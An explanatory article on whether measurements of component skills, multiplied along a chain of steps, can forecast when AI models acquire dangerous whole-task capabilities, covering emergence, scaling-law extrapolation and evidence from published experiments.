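# Chained sub-skill models of dangerous AI capabilities, and whether component skills can forecast them

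## How a chain of skills can make an ability appear suddenly

A chained sub-skill model treats a harmful task that an AI system might carry out, such as breaking into a company's network or producing a pathogen, as a series of steps that must all succeed. It multiplies the chances of success at each step to get the chance of completing the task. Researchers use the model to explain why an ability can be missing from one generation of AI systems and common in the next, even though no underlying skill changed abruptly. Some also use it to forecast abilities. Single steps are usually easier and safer to test than whole attacks, so the practical question is whether measurements of the steps can show when the whole task will become possible.

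A *component skill* is one of the abilities that a larger task requires, and a *component test* measures one of these skills on its own. A *chain* is a sequence of steps that must all succeed for the whole task to succeed, and an *end-to-end test* requires the model to carry out the whole chain. The UK government's AI Security Institute used both kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It gave the Anthropic model hacking puzzles that test specific skills, and a simulated attack of 32 consecutive steps on a corporate network.

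A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government must act. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve companies' published policies it surveyed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Google DeepMind set its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then working out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. Thresholds usually concern a whole task, but tests often cover only parts of it, so someone has to infer ability at the whole task from results on the parts. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain mass-casualty weapons and deploy them, while its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included the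 acquisition of pathogens and a benchmark of biology questions.

### The product model and independence

Write p₁ for the success rate at the first step, p₂ for the second, and so on. The *product model* is the claim that a chain of n steps succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to multi-step reasoning in language models. They state its assumption that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step does not change the chance of success at another.

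Without that assumption a more general formula still holds, the chain rule of probability:

P = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor after the first is a *conditional probability*, the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it is true of every chain. The product model adds the empirical assumption that each of these conditional probabilities equals the success rate that a component test would measure for that step alone.

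Two steps that each succeed half the time show how much a chain's success rate depends on whether its steps are independent. If they are, both succeed in a quarter of attempts. If the model fails both steps on the same difficult targets and passes both on the easy ones, both succeed in half of attempts. If the only method that gets the model through step one makes step two fail, the pair never succeeds. The component scores are identical in all three cases. The possible range is also wide for longer chains. Five steps at 0.9 give 0.59 under independence, but the same scores are consistent with anything from 0.5 to 0.9. With five steps at 0.7, the range is 0 to 0.7.

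### The arithmetic of long chains

When every step has the same success rate p, the product model reduces to P = pⁿ.

| Success rate at each step | Chain of 5 steps | Chain of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0024 | below one in a billion |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.0008 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The first two rows show Wang and colleagues' worked example. Raising the success rate on each of five steps from 0.3 to 0.7 a little more than doubles the component scores, but it multiplies the chance of finishing the chain by about 69. In the twenty-step column, a rise from 0.8 to 0.95 would look like ordinary progress on a component test, but it takes the chain from about one success in 87 attempts to more than one in three.

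Percentage gains compound along the chain. If every step's success rate improves by 1% of its own value, say from 0.900 to 0.909, the chance of completing the chain is multiplied by 1.01 for each step. That is a gain of 5.1% over five steps and 22% over twenty, or roughly n% for n steps. Measurement errors compound in the same way, so testers who overstate each step's success rate by 2% will overstate the chance of completing a twenty-step chain by 49%.

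The length of the chain also determines where the jump occurs. A five-step chain goes from 1% to 50% success as the success rate of each step rises from 0.40 to 0.87. For a twenty-step chain, the same increase happens between 0.79 and 0.97, which is later and over a narrower range. How sudden this looks depends on how quickly successive models cross that range, which the formula does not describe.

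Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the longest task a model can finish at a fixed success rate s. If the model gets each step right with probability p, that length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, a step accuracy of 0.9 allows about 7 steps, 0.99 allows 69 and 0.999 allows 693, so each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the model finish a task about ten times longer. Their derivation assumes that steps are independent, that accuracy is constant and that the model never corrects a mistake, but in their experiments step accuracy did not stay constant.

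Real chains have uneven steps, so an average of component scores can mislead badly. If a model succeeds at nineteen steps with probability 0.99 and at one with probability 0.05, its average score is 0.94. Twenty equal steps at that average would give a 31% chance of finishing the chain, but the actual chance, the product of the twenty scores, is 4%. If a new model raises the weak skill to 0.5, the chance of finishing rises tenfold to 41%, while the average score rises only to 0.97.

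Something like this arithmetic occurs in trained systems. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small image generators on pictures of simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size, then asked for combinations absent from the training pictures. The ability to produce the new combinations appeared suddenly, although the generators had acquired the underlying skills gradually. The result is a little less striking than it sounds, because the researchers built multiplication into the measurement by scoring each image as the product of the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. They also caution against applying their conclusions directly to large models.

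Wang and colleagues used a cleaner design. They invented algebraic puzzles that language models could not have memorised, trained the models on single operations only, and tested them on puzzles that chained two to five operations. After training, the models could solve 22.6% of the longer puzzles they had previously failed in all 128 attempts, with an average success rate of 0.60 on those they could now solve. The product of the step accuracies had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.96 with accuracy on whole puzzles. The two therefore tend to rise together, but the correlation does not establish that they are equal, as a forecast based on the product would require.

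### Why the whole can look absent while every part is present

Suppose testers run an end-to-end test ten times and the model fails every time. If its true success rate is r, the probability of ten straight failures is (1 − r)¹⁰. Setting this probability to 5% gives the upper bound on r at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. So ten straight failures are compatible with a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the general form of this bound for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a given harm. They warned against concluding from so little data that a treatment is harmless.

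Ten attempts is a realistic number for a test. AISI gave the leading models ten attempts each at its 32-step attack because long simulated attacks take a lot of computation. Bringing the upper bound on the success rate below 1% would require 299 attempts with no successes.

Under the product model, a 26% success rate on a twenty-step chain corresponds to a 93% success rate on each step, so ten failures cannot exclude a model that is good at every part of the task. The table's other figures can be converted the same way. Ten attempts at the twenty-step chain would all fail 89% of the time if each step succeeds 80% of the time, 27% of the time if each succeeds 90% of the time, and only about 1% of the time if each succeeds 95% of the time. When the steps are weak, even a large sample can show no successes. A model that succeeds 30% of the time on each of five steps would fail all of 128 attempts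 nearly three times out of four.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that evaluations can usually show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. This is much less of a problem for tests of component skills, at least when the skills are of middling strength. A skill with a success rate of 0.8 produces about eight successes in ten attempts, and testers can watch that rate rise while the end-to-end score is still zero.

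### Emergent abilities and safety planning

The worry about sudden abilities took its present form in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Performance stays near random guessing until models reach some critical size, then rises well above chance. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then its scores jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA showed the same jump at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

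In one of their cases, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context when given a single example. The test checks whether a model can distinguish the senses of a word. GPT-3's developers wrongly suspected that the model's design was at fault and suggested training a different kind. Google later passed the test with PaLM, which has the same general design but 540 billion parameters.

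Wei and colleagues considered the product model's explanation, writing that a score that gives credit only for a perfect final answer "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They judged this incomplete because it doesn't explain why performance on the intermediate steps rises above chance, and because similar jumps occur on classification tasks, where the model only chooses among given answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in restating the definition, notes that it is still disputed whether the jumps are partly an effect of the scoring. For dangerous capabilities, the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one anyway. CSET observes that a model that can almost perform a task is not much more useful than one that cannot perform it at all.

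The word "emergence" also has an older meaning in the study of complex systems, where it describes a whole whose behaviour is hard to work out from its parts, such as an ant colony. In the product model, an ability can jump suddenly without being emergent in this older sense, because the component skills fully account for the jump. If the model is right, someone who has measured the steps can predict an ability that surprises everyone who watches only the end-to-end score.

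A sudden hazardous ability is worse for safety planning than a gradual one because safeguards take time to build. In METR's survey, nine of the twelve companies had set conditions for halting deployment if a dangerous capability emerged before the safeguards against it, and eight had set conditions for halting development. Those commitments work best when there is some warning. If three successive models complete each step of a twenty-step attack at rates of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, their expected successes in ten attempts at the whole attack are 0.1, 1.2 and 3.6. A developer who tests only the whole attack will probably see no successes from the first model, has a fair chance of seeing none from the second, and may get the first clear signal from a model that is already capable. If the ability emerged gradually, the developer would have several generations of low but rising scores in which to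 prepare.

The harm from discovering a dangerous ability late depends partly on whether the model has already been released. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) named the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", in which dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and undetected, and also noted how quickly released models can spread to criminals or hostile governments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers cannot recall a model once they have published its parameters, and other people can remove its safeguards more easily. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) judges a dangerous skill far harder to contain if the model acquires it suddenly than if it develops predictably.

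Researchers disagree about how well component skills can warn of an ability that appears suddenly. Some think they can provide this warning. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) expects sharper forecasts from breaking capability into separate skills, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports predicting in advance when one simple internal mechanism would appear during training. Others think the parts do not predict the whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that strength at reasoning does not establish reliable planning or execution, and that several moderate abilities may be enough in combination. A third view is that the chain helps estimate how large a risk is but cannot predict when an ability will arrive.

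## The view that sudden abilities can be forecast from their parts

If success on a whole task jumps suddenly while the component skills improve steadily, a tester can forecast the jump by measuring the skills in today's models, extending their trends to the next model and multiplying the predicted success rates. This works only if the skills improve smoothly enough to extrapolate and the product roughly matches the success rate for the whole task.

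### How a smooth gain can look like a jump

Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Developers track a model's progress by its *loss*, a penalty that shrinks as the model gives more probability to the correct next token. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, and researchers describe the fall with a *scaling law*, a fitted formula relating a model's size, data or compute to its performance. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the emergent abilities others had reported could result from measuring this smooth improvement with an unsuitable scoring rule.

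Their argument treats each token of an answer as a step in a chain. If the loss on each token is ℓ, the model picks the right token with probability e^(−ℓ). A grader who accepts an answer of L tokens only when every token is right will therefore record

Accuracy ≈ (e^(−ℓ))^L = e^(−Lℓ)

This is the product model with tokens as the steps. Tokens are not really independent, according to a footnote in the paper, but assuming independence still reproduces the shape of the published curves. The table shows the product model's results for a ten-token answer if the loss halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

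| Relative model size | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 6.3 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 3.9 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 2.2 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.88 | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.0625 | 0.94 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

The number of wrong tokens falls from the first row onwards, while the all-or-nothing score stays under 1% for the first two rows and then rises above 50%. The formula depends only on the product of length and loss, so a twenty-token answer would show the same pattern one row later.

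Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by asking GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The models seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly when only exact answers counted. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. On a larger test set, even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula requires.

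Schaeffer and colleagues' survey of other people's results gives the chain model less support. On BIG-bench, a set of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One of them, exact string match, behaves like a chain. The more common rule, multiple-choice grade, gives full credit when the correct option receives the highest probability, so the score can jump on a single choice with no chain involved. For those tasks, a forecaster would have to track the probability the model gives the correct option. Google's LaMDA models improved smoothly when Schaeffer and colleagues scored them that way.

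### Whether the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters

Jason Wei, the first author of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, stood by the earlier reports. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, he argued that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. The same is true of most harms that capability thresholds cover, so the all-or-nothing score should trigger the safeguard. His argument does little to weaken the forecast, which uses the smooth measure only to predict when that score will rise.

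Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised a harder objection in the same article. She said Schaeffer and colleagues had explained past jumps, but not how to predict which measures will show one or when.

Some jumps also remain when accuracy is replaced with a continuous measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the Chinese-language C-Eval, using the probability of the correct answer and the squared error of the model's probabilities. Both measures still improved only after the model's loss had dropped below a certain point, so they would have given a tester no more warning than accuracy. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous measures smooth some jumps but not others. A forecaster therefore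 has to check that a component skill improves smoothly before extending its trend.

### How long a model takes to learn every skill

A token is a very small step, and a dangerous task is made of larger ones. Okawa and colleagues, whose image generators suddenly began to draw unseen combinations of shape, colour and size, offered a simple model of how long it takes to acquire several skills at once. Suppose that at each step of training a model has probability q of acquiring a given skill, and that it never loses a skill it has acquired. After t steps it still lacks the skill with probability (1 − q)^t. If it acquires n skills independently, the chance that it has all of them is

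P = [1 − (1 − q)^t]^n

To find the time at which P reaches a chosen level P\*, take the nth root of both sides, isolate (1 − q)^t and take logarithms:

t\* = ln(1 − P\*^(1/n)) / ln(1 − q), rounded up to a whole step

With q = 0.01, reaching a 50% chance of having every skill takes 69 steps for one skill, 204 for five and 337 for twenty. Each further doubling of the number of skills adds just under 70 steps, so a much more complicated ability arrives only a little later than a moderately complicated one. It also arrives more abruptly relative to the time already spent. The chance of having all twenty skills rises from 1% at step 158 to 50% at step 337, roughly a doubling of training time, while the chance of having a single skill makes the same rise between step 1 and step 69.

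The formula leaves out any difficulty in combining the skills and gives every skill the same chance of being learned next. In the experiment, though, the generators had learned rough shapes and sizes by about the fourth pass through the training data but kept drawing most objects in red, the majority colour, until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, they could draw blue objects that differed in one respect from anything in the training pictures. They needed about forty passes to draw the small blue triangle, which differed in two. The late learning of colour explains most of that jump. Someone tracking the three skills separately would have known that colour was missing, but would have found it hard to predict when the generators would learn it.

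The scoring also contributed to the suddenness. When Okawa and colleagues added the three probabilities for each picture instead of multiplying them, the curve rose smoothly. The pictures are better evidence than the scores, because the triangle visibly turned blue late in training. A test on photographs of celebrities, also scored by multiplying probabilities, only partly reproduced the pattern.

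They also found that the generators learned to change an object's shape only once the training data contained a critical number of examples. This suggests that a component skill can have its own threshold, which would make it harder to forecast abilities from their parts.

### Whether the product gives the right level

Wang and colleagues graded whole puzzles on the final answer alone and graded the steps separately, so the puzzle score was not simply a product of the step scores. When they compared the two, they found correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on four invented systems of algebra, one based on the rotors of an Enigma machine.

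Wang and colleagues give correlations without a slope or an average error, so their correlations do not show whether the product of the component success rates was the right size. If actual success were always exactly half the product, the correlation would still be 1, but every forecast would be double the actual rate. Wang and colleagues do report that accuracy fell with the number of operations along a curve close to pⁿ, which is some evidence about the product's size.

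Two features of the experiment made it easier to forecast with the product of the step scores than it would be in a safety test. The researchers scored each step after supplying the correct results of the earlier ones, which brings the step scores closer to conditional probabilities than ordinary component scores are. They also knew exactly what the steps were. Even so, training improved most skills but made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some operations they had already mastered, so a forecaster cannot assume that every factor in the product will rise.

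In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers taught language models single operations on strings of digits, such as shifting every digit one place to the left or swapping neighbouring digits. They trained a separate short block of input for each operation and left the model itself unchanged. They then asked for two operations in a row and compared the accuracy with the product of the two single accuracies.

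When the model had to perform both operations in one call, average accuracy ranged from 0.9% to 6.4% across four models, and all 27 pairs of operations fell significantly short of the product on every model. When the researchers gave the model the first operation's output in a second call, accuracy ranged from 88.2% to 100%. The 88.2% figure includes a training run in which the model failed to learn a skill, and it rises to 98.1% without that run.

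The product of the component success rates was roughly accurate when the model wrote down its intermediate result and started afresh, but useless when it had to do everything in one call. This is fairly encouraging for forecasts of cyberattacks, in which an AI agent types a command, reads the output and then chooses the next one. But the skills were artificial, and the failure depended on which ones the researchers combined. The same learned skills worked almost perfectly in one call when paired with operations the model had seen alongside them in training.

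In the two-call test, the researchers also chose the order of the steps and passed the results along, so the model did not have to organise the chain. In a chess experiment in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026), the model had to do this itself. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to convert chess positions from standard notation into text diagrams, to reason about such diagrams and to convert them back into notation. When asked to carry out the whole sequence, it produced almost no exactly correct answers, whereas training on the full sequence gave 91%. Choosing and ordering the steps was itself a skill in this experiment, so a product of component success rates that omits it will be too high.

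### Forecasting from very rare successes

The formula e^(−Lℓ) suggests another way to forecast. If loss falls as a power of model size N, accuracy is roughly exp(−cN^(−α)), where c and α are constants for the task. A plot of ln(−ln accuracy) against ln N is then a straight line, which a forecaster could fit to small models and extend to a larger one. But small models usually score zero, and those scores can't be plotted because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

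In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem with a method called PassUntil, which lets a model keep trying a question until it passes once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the model needs K attempts to pass r times, its estimated success rate is r/K, so the method can detect success rates as low as about one in 100,000. One or two passes give only a very rough estimate for any single question, so the method gets its precision by averaging over many questions.

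The researchers trained two series of models, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They fitted the line to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the performance of a model with 2.4 billion. They did this first for each test as a whole, then fitted each question separately and averaged the results. Fitting questions separately allows easy ones to level off while hard ones are still improving. For questions with too few passes to fit, they predicted the loss on the correct answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relation found on easier questions.

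| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from the whole test | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 0.05990 | 0.06550 (9% too high) | 0.05987 (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, second series | 0.04279 | 0.05191 (21% too high) | 0.04402 (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding | 0.00346 | 0.00377 (9% too high) | 0.00352 (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie | 0.002608 | 0.002381 (9% too low) | 0.003112 (19% too high) |

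The first forecast for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, is very close. The worst question-by-question forecast was for Emoji Movie, which asks which film a string of emoji represents. Researchers often cite that test as an example of an emergent ability, and the simpler method did better on it. Still, an error of 19% would matter little for safety planning, because a developer who expected one success in 321 attempts would hardly be surprised to get one in 383.

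The forecasts did not extend far beyond the data used to make them. The 2.4-billion-parameter model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model in the fit. Training data grew in proportion to size, so it took about 2.6 times as much computation to train. No predicted success rate was above 7%, so the test did not cover the steep part of the curve, where an ability goes from rare to common. Hu and colleagues also found tasks on which performance grew faster than their formula allows. They could fit those curves afterwards but did not predict them.

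PassUntil also differs from a component test because it relies on rare successes at the whole task. It needs many attempts, so they must be easy to run and grade. Testers can ask for 100,000 short programs, but AISI could run only ten attempts per model at its 32-step attack. The method also does not work on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide the small differences it is meant to detect. In a long attack, forecasters would most naturally use it on individual steps that a model almost never completes. This would give them a small success rate for each of those steps, instead of zero, to multiply with the rates for the other steps.

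### How many skills a larger model can combine

In e^(−Lℓ), halving the loss exactly offsets doubling the length of the answer. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) derives a similar trade-off for skills. It divides a model's loss into a part that no model can remove, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable, and an *excess loss* that reflects what the model has misunderstood. By the scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the excess loss falls by a factor of about 1.9 when model size and training data both grow tenfold, which Arora and Goyal round to a halving.

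The theory represents language as a large collection of short passages, each of which requires a random handful of skills. Multiple-choice questions test whether the language model understands a passage. Its competence at a pair of skills is the share of these questions it answers correctly on passages that require both.

If a larger model has half the excess loss of a smaller one, it fails on pairs of joined passages as often as the smaller model fails on single passages, because each pair offers twice as many chances of a mistake at half the rate. Arora and Goyal then use random-graph theory to show that their guarantee for the smaller model on single skills also holds for the larger model on pairs of skills. Each doubling of the group size, from one skill to two, then four, then eight, requires a tenfold increase in both model size and data, and therefore about a hundred times as much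 computation.

The argument assumes that the scaling law continues to hold, that performance on the comprehension questions closely tracks excess loss, and that each passage draws its skills at random. The last assumption is the hardest to apply to a dangerous task, because the task's steps come in a fixed combination that may be rare in the training data. The results are also lower bounds on competence across most combinations, so they don't predict when a model will become competent at any particular one. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that they cannot predict how fast loss falls within a specialised body of text, as a forecast about virology or network intrusion would require.

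Their theory does not produce a sudden jump either, and they prefer the term "slow emergence". Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, present a related theory that does. In it, advanced skills have prerequisites, and a language model can combine two skills if a path of combinations learned in training connects them. As the training data grow, separate clusters of connected skills abruptly merge into one large network, and the model becomes able to combine most pairs of skills. Whether these theories predict gradual or sudden improvement therefore depends on how they define combining skills, and experiments are needed to determine which definition fits real models.

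### Tests on models during training

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for such an order in nine open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 saved versions of each from different points in training. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form or into capitals, and 38 composite tasks that chained them, such as turning "write" into "WRITING". The models mostly learned the composite tasks after their components. They also reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models.

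That supports the use of *precursor capabilities*, component skills that testers measure because they expect them to appear before the dangerous ability. However, some of the order is built into the tasks. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) notes that, for linked tasks in general, success on a composite task may already entail competence at its component. A model that can write "WRITING" can evidently produce capitals, so it would be odd if the composite came first. A useful warning depends on the delay between the two, and a consistent order does not show how long that delay is.

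Liu and colleagues also estimated the whole learning curve of held-out composite tasks, accounting for 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. They compared the model's internal activity on the held-out task with its activity on other tasks, then combined the scores of the most similar ones. The estimate for each point in training used the other tasks' scores at that same point, so it filled in a missing measurement without looking ahead. They recorded internal activity only on prompts that the model had answered correctly, which means that the model could already do the task. They also dropped tasks whose scores hardly changed, mostly word-reversal tasks that stayed at zero throughout. The method could help a developer estimate an untested ability, but it can't forecast one that the model still lacks.

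In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) examined what component scores indicate about the next stage of training. Qu trained three small language models on artificial chained tasks using reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for correct final answers. Some versions performed every step reliably but did not improve at the whole chain, because they never produced a complete solution during training and so never earned a reward. After a modest amount of training on worked examples of whole chains, the models succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. The models in Wang and colleagues' study did not face this obstacle because they earned rewards for single operations.

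Models with equally good component scores can therefore differ greatly in how close they are to the full ability. Qu proposes measuring, before training starts, how well the model performs each step and how often it completes the whole task over many attempts. If the model scores well on the steps but never completes the task, that would indicate that it mainly needs to learn to combine its skills. If it completes the task but fails the component tests, that would suggest that the testers chose the wrong components, or that the model has found an *alternative route*, a different way of achieving a step or the whole task. Qu has not yet shown that the step scores improve a forecast that already uses the rate of complete solutions.

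## The view that the parts do not foretell the whole

Qu's models could perform every step of a chain but never completed a whole chain. Failures like that support a more sceptical view, that good component scores are little help in predicting when a model will manage the whole task. Sceptics give four main reasons: some abilities improve along a curve that multiplying component scores cannot produce, combining skills may be a separate skill, the list of steps may be wrong, and a trend that held for years can change within months.

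### The shape of the curve

The PassUntil forecasts use a plot of ln(−ln p) against ln N. A single step that follows the scaling law exp(−cN^(−α)) appears on this plot as a straight line of steepness α. Hu and colleagues proved that a chain of such steps forms a straight line only if all the steps improve at the same rate α. Otherwise the chain's curve keeps flattening as N grows.

Multiplying success rates means adding their negative logarithms, so for the whole chain

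−ln P = c₁N^(−α₁) + c₂N^(−α₂) + …

The steepness of the chain's curve at any size is an average of the α values, weighted by each step's term. Steps with a large α improve quickly, so their terms soon shrink. This shifts the weight to the slower steps and lowers the average, which eventually approaches the α of the step that improves most slowly.

Take a chain of two steps with −ln p₁ = 8/N and −ln p₂ = 2/N^0.25.

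| Model size N | Success at step 1 | Success at step 2 | Success at both | Step 1's share of −ln P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0.00005 | 80% |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 33% |
| 256 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 6% |

Between the first two rows, −ln P falls from 10 to 1.5, which is 15% of its starting value. A forecaster with only the whole-task scores would extend the straight line, expect −ln P to fall to 15% of its value again, and predict a success rate of 0.80 at N = 256. The true value is 0.59, because almost all the remaining failures come from step 2, which improves slowly.

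On an ordinary scale, the same chain still seems to improve suddenly, from almost never succeeding to succeeding more than one time in five. The two descriptions are compatible because taking logarithms twice removes the abruptness found in any ability that follows a scaling law, even one with a single step, and shows only whether progress is faster or slower than the law predicts. Hu and colleagues point out that accelerating, steady and slowing curves all resemble exponential growth when performance first becomes noticeable.

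The theorem is therefore a reason for caution about extrapolating whole-task scores, and if anything it supports component tests. A forecaster who extended each step's trend line separately would correctly predict 0.97 × 0.61.

The main difficulty for chained models is tasks on which success grows faster than a scaling law allows, because a chain cannot produce such growth if each of its steps follows a scaling law. Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight tasks that require following an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. Success grew faster than a scaling law allows on five of them. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the curve.

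Their alternative explanation is that a model contains several *circuits*, internal mechanisms that can each solve the task alone. They call the rule for combining circuits "majority voting", but their formula takes the maximum, so the best circuit alone determines the success rate. Suppose one circuit has −ln p = 4/N^0.25 and another has −ln p = 64/N, where p is the circuit's success rate. The first is better at N = 1 and N = 16, where it succeeds 2% and 14% of the time. Extending its straight line gives a forecast of 37% at N = 256, but by then the second circuit has overtaken it and succeeds 78% of the time.

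The evidence for this explanation is thin. Each task had only 20 questions, and the largest model had 2.4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues fitted a version that blends two circuits and has four adjustable numbers, while a straight line has two. With at most seven model sizes to fit, this version was almost guaranteed to match the data more closely than a straight line, and they call their validation "superficial".

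They also describe these tasks as tests of one skill each. If that is right, the acceleration happened within single skills. This undermines the part of a component forecast that extends each skill's past trend to the next model, but it is not evidence against multiplying the steps together. Hu and colleagues warn that a stronger, still unknown circuit could take over in a sufficiently large model and make any curve fitted to early progress useless.

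### Combining skills as a skill of its own

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) tested GPT-3 models on questions that joined two facts, and on each fact separately. The *compositionality gap* is the share of joined questions a model gets wrong, out of those for which it knows both facts. The gap stayed at roughly 40% as the models grew, because larger models improved faster at recalling facts than at joining them. It narrowed when the models wrote out their reasoning.

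If the gap were constant, a forecaster could easily correct for it by multiplying the product for a two-step task by 0.6. Long chains are harder, because a chain of twenty steps has nineteen handovers, where the model must carry the result of one step into the next. Even with perfect scores on every step, the model would finish the chain only about once in 16,000 attempts if each handover succeeded 60% of the time. It would finish 38% of the time at 95% per handover, and 83% of the time at 99%. The whole ability could therefore appear suddenly as handovers improved, with no change in the component scores because they were already perfect.

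Whether component skills can forecast dangerous capabilities now depends largely on the effect of reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to combine skills or only brings out what the model could already do.

Wang and colleagues take the first position but also set out the case for the second. Part of that case is that a model earns no reward for solutions it never produces, which is the obstacle Qu's models met. They also cite Yue and colleagues (2025) as finding that a trained model often does better than the original on a single attempt but solves fewer problems when both have many attempts.

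Wang and colleagues attribute this to training's uneven effect on individual problems. If the original model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, it will almost certainly solve both given 128 attempts at each. If training then raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to 0.1%, the average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but the chance of solving the second problem in 128 attempts falls to 12%. The original model can therefore be more useful to someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a success, even though the trained model is more useful for a single try.

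On the other side, Wang et al. cite 2025 experiments by Yuan et al., Cheng et al. and Park et al. The experiments used artificial tasks designed to separate single skills from their combination. The trained models solved substantially more problems than the original models, even when those had many attempts.

In Wang and colleagues' own experiment, training on single operations alone made some longer puzzles solvable, which is the best evidence against the idea that composition is always a separate skill. But they counted a puzzle as newly solvable once its success rate reached 12.5%, and more than three quarters of the puzzles did not reach that rate. Weak individual steps or an inability to combine good ones could explain those failures.

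The dispute matters for early warning. If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model can already do occasionally, testers can look for rare successes before that training begins and roughly predict which abilities it will strengthen. But if it teaches the model to combine skills in new ways, a dangerous ability could appear between two versions with almost identical component scores.

Testers can partly deal with this by treating the handover between steps as another component skill. A twenty-step attack has nineteen pairs of consecutive steps, and testing each pair takes far fewer resources than running the whole attack. Pair tests would have exposed the failures in *When Skills Fail to Compose*, where models that had learned two operations could rarely perform both in one call. They would be less useful in the chess experiment, where the model had to work out which steps to take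 and in what order.

### An incomplete list of steps

A component forecast starts from a list of steps. If the list omits one, the forecast will be too high. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time give a 60% chance of finishing, but an unlisted eleventh step with a 10% success rate reduces it to 6%.

A chained estimate can also be too low, because the model may find a way around a step that the testers thought essential. If a model has a 0.9 chance of passing each of four steps and a 0.02 chance of passing a fifth, its estimated chance of completing the chain is 1.3%. If a new method makes the fifth step unnecessary, that chance rises to 66%, although none of the component scores has changed. Underestimating a model is worse for safety than overestimating it, because the developer then builds safeguards too late rather than too early.

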